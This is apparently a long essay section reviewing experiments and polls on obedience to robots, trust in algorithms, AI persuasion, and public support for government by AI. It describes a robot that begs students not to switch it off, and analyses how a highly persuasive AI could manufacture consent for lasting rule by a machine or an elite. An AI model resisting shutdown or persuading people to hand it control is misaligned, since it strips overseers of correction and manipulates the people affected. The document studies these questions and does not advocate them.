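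When someone tried to stop, the experimenter asked them to continue, then became more insistent, and finally said that the experiment required it. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), by two of the researchers, explains that they modelled this script on the psychologist Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience. In their experiment, 86% of people obeyed the human for the full 80 minutes, and 46% obeyed the robot. Many argued with the robot or offered it compromises. Some thought it might be broken and carried on anyway.

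The percentages come from small groups, 12 of 14 people and 6 of 13, so the true rate of obedience to the robot could plausibly lie anywhere between about 23% and 71%. An operator in the next room secretly controlled the robot, and Vice reports that some participants realised this. Those people may have been obeying the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes a similar caution from the researchers that people might treat a human as the real authority behind the robot.

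In *Please continue, we need more data* (2016), Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues followed this up with experiments on the same kind of task. They compared a human experimenter with robots that had different bodies and with a remote-controlled robot. About half of the participants kept working for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The robot's body and apparent independence made no detectable difference, and the researchers suspected that the robot's perceived status mattered more. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (2025), Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland found that people obeyed a human supervisor more often than a humanoid robot and worked faster for the human.

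Researchers have also tested whether people will obey a robot that tells them to hurt someone. In Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told people to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 people continued to the highest level, according to the British Psychological Society. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) repeated a milder form of the experiment, with 20 people instructed by a professor and 20 by a humanoid robot. Researchers may now use only the first ten buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts, according to Science in Poland. Nearly everyone obeyed, with no detectable difference between the two groups.

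With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. If 90% of people would obey a professor and 70% would obey a robot, an experiment of this size would probably not detect that difference. The study also stopped at 150 volts, so it leaves out the stage at which many of Milgram's participants refused.

Psychologists disagree about why people obey in such experiments. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that participants identify with science and want to help it. Critics reply that many of Milgram's participants were plainly acting against their own values. In either case, the robots' authority came from the university that had chosen them and put them in charge. The experiments are therefore closer to an elite installing a machine to manage the people it rules than to a superintelligence arriving with no human institution behind it.

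### Following a robot that had already failed

People may also follow a machine because they think it knows something they don't. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to see whether people would trust a robot to lead them out. There were 42 volunteers, most of them college students, according to TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots*. The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room to fill in a survey. For half of the people in the main experiment, it went to the wrong room first. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building.

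All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. The other volunteers took part in small variations. A researcher told some of them that the robot had broken down, and most of that group still followed it. In another variation, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the door. Two of the six people tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot, and two left the way they had come.

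Following any sign is reasonable in a smoky corridor, and the volunteers had only seconds to decide. The experiment also had no human guide for comparison, so it cannot show that people trusted the robot more than they would have trusted a person. But in an earlier study by the same researchers, which simulated an evacuation on a computer screen, people stopped trusting a robot once it made a mistake. People may therefore act differently around a machine than they do in an imagined version of the same situation, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys.

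### Taking a machine's advice

People react differently to a machine's mistakes when they have time to think. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one such reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions and how far off they were. Everyone then chose whether to tie a cash bonus to the model's predictions or to a human's. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

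Under Raz's account of authority, these people should have deferred to the model, because deferring would have served their own aims better. They seem to have forgiven human errors more easily than the same errors from a machine.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants estimated something, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was identical for everyone, but some people heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

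weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In one of the experiments, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 70 kg and then heard 80 kg would, on average, revise the guess to 74.5 kg if the advice came from an algorithm and to 73 kg if it came from people. The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's answer and their own. Professional forecasters in national security hardly changed their estimates in response to either kind of advice, and were less accurate as a result.

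Part of the disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the model's errors, while Logg and her colleagues gave no feedback on the algorithm's performance. *A systematic review of algorithm aversion in augmented decision making*, by Jason Burton, Mari-Klara Stein and Tina Blegind Jensen (2020), also points to people's expectations of algorithms, their expertise and how much control they keep over the decision.

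Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues combined the results of 163 studies with about 82,000 participants in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025). They found that people tend to prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task does not require treating anyone as an individual. People therefore tend to welcome AI for detecting fraud but dislike it for therapy or job interviews.

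Governments do both kinds of work. A machine ruler that predicts floods meets both conditions fairly easily, while one that decides who gets parole has to convince people that it considers their circumstances. A much more capable system might consider them better than an overworked official does. If so, aversion to machines would protect people less as the machines improved.

### Machines in government offices

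Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, studied a fairly minor government decision. In October 2020 they asked 970 Americans to imagine that they had applied for welfare and their application needed a reviewer. Each person saw three pairs of possible reviewers and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether each reviewer was an official or an algorithm and how much training it had, along with the race and gender of the officials. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each feature affects people's choices.

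Respondents were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer who was a government official, and about 30 points more likely to choose one with five or six years of training than one with less than a year. They apparently cared more about competence than about whether the reviewer was human, although it is unclear what they thought "years of training" meant for an algorithm. They expected officials to treat people more equitably.

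The results also depended on whom the algorithm would replace. Black respondents preferred a Black official to the algorithm, but had no clear preference between the algorithm and an official of another race. People who expect little understanding from officials may have less reason to object when a machine takes over. However, the survey predates ChatGPT, and respondents had nothing at stake.

Party loyalty can have a similar effect. *Ad Machina*, an American experiment from the summer of 2024 with about 2,500 respondents, asked whether an AI should set the interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Donald Trump, a Republican, had appointed Jerome Powell, its chair at the time, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him. The researchers could therefore truthfully describe Powell to any respondent as either a Republican president's choice or a Democratic president's choice.

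Support for the AI was higher among people who heard that the other party's president had appointed Powell. Among those whose view of him changed because of the message, support for handing the decision to the AI rose by more than 45%. That estimate leaves out people who ignored the message or already knew Powell's history, so the effect across all respondents was smaller.

The leading families of Genoa accepted a podestà for much the same reason. But preferring a machine to an opponent does not necessarily mean accepting rule by machines. Respondents might change their minds if their own party returned to power, or if they learned which party the machine's owners supported. Interest rates are also an unusual case, since unelected experts already set them.

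#### Working for an algorithm

People may come to accept machines in government after taking orders from one. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this idea in February 2023 with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They invited 2,375 people, of whom 1,502 completed the final survey.

The workers first gave their views on using algorithms in policing, parole, welfare and other areas. They could then apply for a job that paid $3 or settle for one that paid $1. Some heard that an algorithm had decided which job they would get, while others heard that a staff member called Daniel or Danielle had. The researchers actually assigned the jobs at random, and the work was the same in both. Several days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers about algorithms in government again.

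Participants with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". But their views on algorithms in government did not change detectably, whether or not they got the better job.

The workers' job was to rate short comments by experts, and some read mostly favourable or mostly unfavourable comments about AI. Both kinds changed workers' views, and the favourable comments shifted them by about 0.04 points on the study's scale, at least four times the largest estimate for having an algorithmic boss. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) reports that reading about benefits made even initially sceptical workers more supportive, and that reading about risks reduced support.

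The lack of an effect may only mean that a single eight-minute job is too little experience to change anyone's politics. Workers who lose a home or a career because of an algorithm might draw stronger conclusions. Still, a ruler who introduced machines gradually could not count on familiarity alone to win people over. The workers' lower effort is also a mild form of the foot-dragging that Scott saw in Malaysia, although they may simply have been disappointed.

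#### Choosing sites for wind turbines

Governments are more likely to start by letting AI make proposals that officials can reject. Lünich, Roth and Starke (*With AI through the energy crisis?*, 2026) asked 1,205 Germans about such an arrangement in July and August 2022, when the war in Ukraine had made energy scarce. Some respondents read about an AI that used geographical data and information about local opinion to propose sites for wind turbines. Others read about a citizens' council that proposed the sites. In both cases a regional authority made the final decision.

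Respondents thought people like them had slightly more influence with the citizens' council, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. They rated the two procedures about equally on fairness, their chances of achieving their goals and the decision itself. Half of the respondents also read a minister's warning that energy had become a weapon. This did not make them more willing to accept the AI, so the experiment does not support the idea that people hand power to machines in an emergency. But the war was already in the news every day, so the warning may have added little.

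The study compared an AI with a citizens' council, an unusually democratic alternative, since Germany does not normally let such councils choose sites. The AI might have looked better next to an ordinary planning office. Respondents also judged an AI that only gave advice, and the results might have been quite different if it had made the final decision.

### A rule that an AI designed to win votes

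Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind let people vote on an AI's work in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In an investment game played for real money, four players received coins, usually with one getting more than the other three. Each decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then determined how to share it out.

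Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 4, while each poor player has 4 and puts in all of them. The fund grows from 16 coins to 25.6. The table shows what each player would receive under three common ideas of fairness.

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.0 | 7.5 |

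To develop the AI's rule, the researchers first trained simulated players to imitate how real people had played and voted. They then had the AI try out rules on these players and keep adjusting them to win more votes. The resulting rule was closest to the last one in the table but gave almost nothing to players who put in less than about half their coins.

New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under another, and voted on which to use for a final ten rounds. The AI's rule won a majority against each of the three rules above. It also beat the payments chosen by people whom the researchers had trained as referees.

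The players knew what they were voting for because they had played under both rules and seen how many coins they earned. This is close to the independent check on results that Rost thinks a ruler needs to be legitimate. But few government policies show their full effects as quickly as a ten-round game. An AI that maximises votes can also win by favouring three poor players over one rich one, and Koster and his colleagues warn of a tyranny of the majority. They present their method as a way to design rules for people to consider, and do not recommend government by AI.

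### Persuading better than experts

In DeepMind's game, the AI won votes by paying people in a way they liked, but an AI could also win agreement by talking to people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

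In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the policy again. Nobody told them which it was. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points by which they changed opinion | AI's lead over them |
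|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI to practise against | 9.7 | 4.1 |

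The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved so little that it could have been chance. No individual human reliably did better than the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached ones. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable claims, down from about 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed opinions more. This doesn't prove that the claims made the AI more persuasive, since the limit changed speed,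 length and content at once.

A fourth experiment tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on giving was also too small to detect after about four and a half months.

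All the participants were paid, had agreed to talk and were dealing with strangers. Persuading people to support a policy is also much easier than persuading them to give up control of their government. A more capable system could have other advantages, though. *Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI can write many possible replies and choose the most persuasive. It never gets tired, and it can adjust its messages using what it has learned from everyone else it has talked to.

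### Consent or manipulation

Superior persuasion makes it hard to tell whether people have consented to something or been manipulated into it. A common test is whether the influence gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves or gets around their judgement, for example by lying or exploiting a fear. At first glance, the AI in these experiments persuaded people rather than manipulating them, because it was instructed to provide information.

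But people could not really judge what it told them. Hardly anyone can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation. How strongly people suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. A persuader could also badly mislead people with only true claims, by choosing those that favour one side.

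Suppose the company in the town with automated waterworks asks the residents to approve its control system for another thirty years. If the system is good for them, there is a 90% chance they will vote yes. If it is bad for them and the company has ordinary spokesmen, the chance is 30%. An outsider who began with even odds could be 75% confident after a yes vote that the system was good. If a skilled AI raises the chance of a yes vote for a bad system to 85%, the outsider could be only 51% confident. The vote would be almost no evidence of whether the system was good, even though the residents would feel just as sure of their choice.

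That the effect fades does not necessarily help residents. A resident might change her mind back within a few months, but by then she would have approved a thirty-year term for the system. Consent to lasting rule therefore seems to require repeated votes, or at least a long delay between the argument and the decision. Even a delay may not be enough if the AI talks to residents every day, because the AI can renew the effect before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test repeated conversations.

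An AI can be very persuasive without being manipulative, because good arguments often persuade people by being right. People who refused to listen to anyone who argues well would be worse informed. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a chatbot could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

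One safeguard is to have an equally capable AI argue the other side. If people still approve after hearing the debate, that is better evidence that they have good reasons to. However, the companies that supply the AI can decide which positions it will argue for, so an elite that controlled every capable system could prevent a fair debate. Under a single superintelligence, this safeguard would be unavailable because there would be no equally capable AI to argue against it.

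### From short experiments to lasting rule

Volunteers in Manitoba who obeyed the robot lost at most 80 minutes. Giving up a house or the right to vote would be a far greater loss, so people would probably refuse such an order more often. But the volunteers faced no punishment for leaving, whereas a ruler can punish people who disobey, which could make refusal less common. The experiments don't show which difference would matter more. If fear led people to obey orders they would otherwise refuse, their obedience would be acquiescence.

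People in several of these studies also kept some control. The German authority could reject the AI's sites, and the players in DeepMind's game could vote for another rule. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only two percentile points. Such results suggest that people may accept a machine's authority while they can still correct it. They are weak evidence about authority that nobody can take back. They also suggest that a ruler could win acceptance by letting people adjust details that make little difference.

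People who can switch a machine off do not always do so. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2018 German experiment in which 89 students worked with a Nao robot and then had to turn it off. In 43 cases the robot said it was afraid of the dark and begged them not to. The World Economic Forum (2018) reports that 13 of these 43 students left it on, and that people took about three times as long to decide when it objected. Most students still turned it off, and leaving it on did them no harm. In the town, residents would have a better reason to hesitate, because nobody there still knows how to run the pumps by hand.

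The volunteers also had leverage that people under a powerful machine's authority might lack. A student who walked out of the laboratory in Manitoba deprived the researchers of data they wanted, and the university's ethics rules protected her. None of these experiments put people under a machine that could operate without their cooperation, so they provide evidence about whether people would want to resist, but almost none about whether resistance would work.

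## Opinion surveys on rule by AI and on its development

In polls that ask people whether they would let AI govern them, the share who agree ranges from under 4% to about 75%, depending heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### How the question changes the answer

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, runs a series of international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the ninth round, 36.6% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who does. Another 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves.

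Although one question concerns elected representatives and the other concerns community decisions, about nine in ten of the people who thought AI could decide better than politicians must have preferred some other arrangement for their own community. Even on the assumption that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% of participants said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. These participants seem to agree with Estlund that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule.

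The Collective Intelligence Project's best-known figure comes from its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But someone can trust a chatbot more than a politician and want neither to have more power. The organisation has sometimes blurred this difference. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* puts a finding about who would make better decisions under a heading about trust.

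In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians (World Economic Forum, *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?*). When the university asked a different question in 2021, 51% of Europeans and about 75% of Chinese respondents supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI (The Jakarta Post, *Make way for the Al-Raj*, 2026). This doesn't necessarily mean that support doubled in two years. König (2022) points out in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government and politics* that some people may have agreed in 2021 because they wanted a smaller parliament.

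In autumn 2025 the American pollster Rasmussen asked likely voters aged 18 to 39 whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support taking power away from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions. The Washington Times (2025) reports that 41% said they would. When asked about giving AI control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war, 35% were in favour.

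Academic surveys have found much less support for replacing politicians. König asked Germans about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to taking decisions in place of politicians. Average support fell as the AI's authority grew, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, asked people in the United Kingdom and Japan about two uses, on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"):

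| Use of AI | Average in the UK | Average in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

British respondents preferred AI assistance to replacement by AI, but many wanted neither. Nearly four in five gave replacement the lowest possible score, and almost half did not support assistance at all.

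The surveys also differ in who ran them and who answered.

| Survey | Who was behind it | Who answered | Limits of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues, round 9 | Collective Intelligence Project, which wants more public input into AI | 1,103 people in 69 countries | Not representative: internet users from the recruitment site Prolific, 67% of them under 35 |
| IE University, 2019 | The university's Center for the Governance of Change | 2,500 adults in seven European countries | About 360 people per country on average, so national results are rough |
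| Rasmussen, 2025 | The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank | 1,496 American likely voters aged 18 to 39 | Says nothing about older people or non-voters |
| Pickering and colleagues | Academics | 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan | Representative by age, gender and politics, but leaves out people with incomplete answers |
| König | An academic | 1,115 Germans aged 18 to 74 | Recruited from a representative online panel, before ChatGPT |

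The Collective Intelligence Project has described its participants inconsistently. It called them a representative sample of the globe in its 2025 index, but warned in its account of the ninth round that the survey is not a nationally representative poll.

### Contempt for politicians or trust in machines?

Many commentators think such answers express contempt for politicians more than trust in machines. Diego Rubio, who directed IE University's centre, linked its 2019 result to growing mistrust of governments. Discussing the Heartland poll, the political scientist Robert Wyllie argued that young Americans are more pessimistic about technology than earlier generations, so their answers mainly reveal dissatisfaction with human government.

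A later poll supports his premise. In October 2026, ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos asked 2,545 American adults about AI. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of those under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. Trust in AI is therefore an unlikely reason for the most pessimistic age group to want it in charge.

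Contempt for politicians is also a plausible explanation, because the wording only requires respondents to rank AI against politicians. Someone who rates AI at 4 out of 10 and politicians at 2 will agree that AI would decide better, and so will someone who rates them at 9 and 7.

König tested whether contempt for politicians makes people want AI to govern by measuring satisfaction with democracy, alienation from politics and trust in institutions. People who were less satisfied with democracy were slightly more willing to let AI replace politicians, but he found little other sign of a connection. Populists, who want politics to carry out the will of the people directly, were less willing than others to accept such a replacement.

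In Japan, people who trusted the government more were also more favourable to using AI, both to help politicians and to replace them, but the difference was small. A respondent at the top of the seven-point trust scale scored about 0.3 points higher on replacement than an otherwise similar respondent at the bottom. In the UK, trust in government was associated with support for AI that helps politicians but had no detectable link with support for replacing them. In both countries, people's opinions of AI predicted their answers better than their trust in government did.

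People on the political right were more favourable to AI government in two of the surveys. In the Heartland poll, 55% of conservatives supported giving AI control of most policy, compared with 28% of liberals. The other survey showed the same pattern in the UK. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute thinks American conservatives are more cynical about institutions. Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress at the time, so these conservatives were not simply trying to escape rule by the other party, as some respondents in the Federal Reserve experiment may have been.

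Contempt for politicians probably explains a good part of why people rank AI above them, but much less of why some want AI to take over. Discontented people may want more influence for themselves. In the ninth Global Dialogue, 48.7% of respondents said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would change nothing. 77.2% said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a personal report on how a decision would affect their household.

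### The pace of AI and the people who control it

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

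Most people who are worried about AI want companies to slow down, and fewer want them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a mid-September poll of 2,051 adults. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

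These polls followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking into computer systems and warnings from the heads of AI companies. This news may have changed opinion on the pace of AI very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% already held that view in February. Three years earlier, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, as reported in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. The questions differed, so the figures do not show that concern fell, but most Americans apparently wanted caution well before the latest incidents.

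The public seems to be more afraid of people with AI than of AI acting alone. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Only 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Global Dialogues, 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted AI companies. A technologically advantaged elite could therefore face hostility from people who use and like its products. Opinions of AI itself were also mixed in the ABC poll, where 50% of Americans said it was good for them personally but 57% said it was bad for society.

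The public distrusts AI companies but disagrees about who should control them. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 28% of voters wanted the technology industry itself to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. In an earlier Fox News poll, 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. About half of respondents in the ABC poll trusted neither party to handle AI. An elite could exploit these divisions, since people who want restraint may fail to unite behind anyone able to impose it. People agree more about the rules themselves. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

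### Banning superintelligence

A few polls have asked specifically about AI that surpasses humans. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute, which campaigns against developing superintelligence under present conditions, reported that 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to build it at all. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

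The 64% combines people who would accept a superintelligence after enough testing with people who would never accept one. The two groups would probably act together while nobody could prove such a system safe, but a convincing proof could divide them. A company could also divide them by persuading the first group that it had such a proof, whether or not it did.

In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. YouGov conducted the poll for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. In the United States, a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll found that 63% of voters thought regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, while 21% did not know.

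All three organisations favour tighter limits on AI, so they have a reason to choose questions and publicise answers that support their position. Their results may still be accurate, especially when an established pollster did the work. The results also concern whether to build a superintelligence, and someone who wants to prevent one might still acquiesce to its rule, or even accept it, once it existed.

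### Outside the United States and Europe

Concern about AI is weaker in much of the world than in the United States. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew survey of adults in 25 countries, found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. It also found that 89% of adults in India trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States.

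The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found a similar gap between richer and poorer countries. About 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People in poorer countries may expect more from AI because they have fewer doctors, teachers and reliable officials. But such surveys often recruit people online, so they overrepresent city dwellers and graduates in countries where many people have no internet connection.

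Japanese respondents were more favourable than British respondents to both uses of AI in parliament, but on average they still leaned against each. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, found that people in both countries were relatively open to AI for routine administration and less open to it for complex decisions. Support was again higher in Japan.

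### Approval of social credit in China

Most of these surveys concern arrangements that do not yet exist, but in China's social credit systems an elite already uses data and technology to reward and punish people. These systems include local government schemes, official blacklists of people who ignore court judgments, and commercial credit scores. They are not the single nationwide score that foreign accounts often describe, and many involve little AI.

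The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users in 2018 for *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). About 80% approved of social credit systems, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Approval was stronger among people who were older, richer, better educated or living in cities, even though educated city dwellers might be expected to worry most about surveillance. Kostka found that many respondents saw the systems as a way to make companies and other people more honest where the law did this badly. Richer people may also get more from the systems, such as easier loans.

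Her explanation resembles Hechter's theory that people accept rulers who provide what they want from a government. Still, most of her respondents had used commercial schemes, which are voluntary and offer benefits such as renting a bicycle without a deposit. Only about 7% said they took part in a local government scheme, so many were judging government systems they had not knowingly experienced.

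In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested whether people would still support the systems if they knew more about them. They surveyed 750 college students in three regions. Some read that the authorities could use the systems for repression, others read about the systems' role in keeping social order, and a control group read neither. Reading about repression significantly reduced support. Reading about social order did not increase it, perhaps because state media had already made that argument familiar. In a separate national survey of 2,028 internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media were more supportive.

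The experiment suggests that part of the approval depends on people not knowing about the repression. Digital repression is easy to overlook because the authorities can punish a few activists without troubling anyone else. Fear is unlikely to explain the fall in support, since reading about government repression would give a frightened student more reason to praise the system than to criticise it. But the students may have guessed what the researchers expected, and they were younger and better educated than most Chinese people. The study also did not test whether the effect lasted.

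An elite that controls the news can therefore gain approval that would shrink if people knew how it used its technology. This approval is sincere, so it still counts as acceptance, but it would meet Held's ideal of fully informed approval only if people would still approve once they knew this.

### Fear of answering frankly

Some of Kostka's respondents may also have lied. People in a country that punishes dissent have reason to falsify their preferences in a survey, particularly an online one about surveillance. The 1% disapproval rate seems very low, and critics may have chosen "neutral" as a safe answer. If every neutral respondent secretly disapproved, opposition would be 20%.

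Researchers can estimate hidden opinions with a list experiment. Half the respondents get four harmless statements, and the other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion about the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

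In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg used list experiments in China and found support for the regime roughly 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. Taking 25 points off the 80% approval Kostka found for the credit scheme would leave 55%, still a majority. That figure is only an illustration, because people may be more afraid to criticise the regime than a credit scheme. List experiments can also understate support if people count carelessly when the list gets longer.

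### Opinions about an unfamiliar future

Few people have thought about whether an AI should control public policy, but most will answer if a pollster asks. Survey researchers call answers with no settled opinion behind them non-attitudes. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "1975 Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion on it.

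Non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no real opinion, can make an unpopular idea look fairly popular. Suppose 60% of people have a real opinion about government by AI, and a fifth of them favour it. If the other 40% pick "yes" or "no" at random, the poll will show 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32% in favour, though only 12% of the public hold that view. Some of the 35% who told Rasmussen they would give AI control of the world's largest armies may have answered at random.

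Offering people a "don't know" option reduces the problem. Pew's February poll on the pace of AI included "not sure", and 16% chose it. In the AP-NORC poll, virtually everyone chose one of the three opinions about pace. Almost the same share said "too fast" as in Pew's poll, but the share saying "about right" or "too slow" was 14 points higher. The polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that uncertain people had inflated the share saying "too fast". In their study of AI in parliament, Pickering and colleagues excluded anyone who answered "don't know" or did not answer, and their final British sample was a quarter smaller than the number surveyed. Their averages therefore describe people willing to take a position.

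Careless answers are a related problem, especially among young people who sign up online to take surveys for small payments. In 2024, Pew Research Center reported that 12% of respondents under 30 in one such survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Pollsters can avoid much of this by choosing people at random. Pew drew the 5,119 people in its February poll from a panel of randomly selected adults, according to its *Methodology* (2026).

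Leading wording can push even attentive people towards an answer. A 2025 Axios Harris poll offered a choice between getting AI right, even if progress was slower, and rushing development at the risk of mistakes, and 77% chose the first (The Daily Beast, *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, 2025). Hardly anyone favours mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how much speed people would give up. The Fox News poll from December 2025 is better evidence because it made both options attractive: a careful approach that manages risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten voters still chose care. When pollsters simply asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, more typically between 60% and 71% said it was. The 71% comes from early May 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

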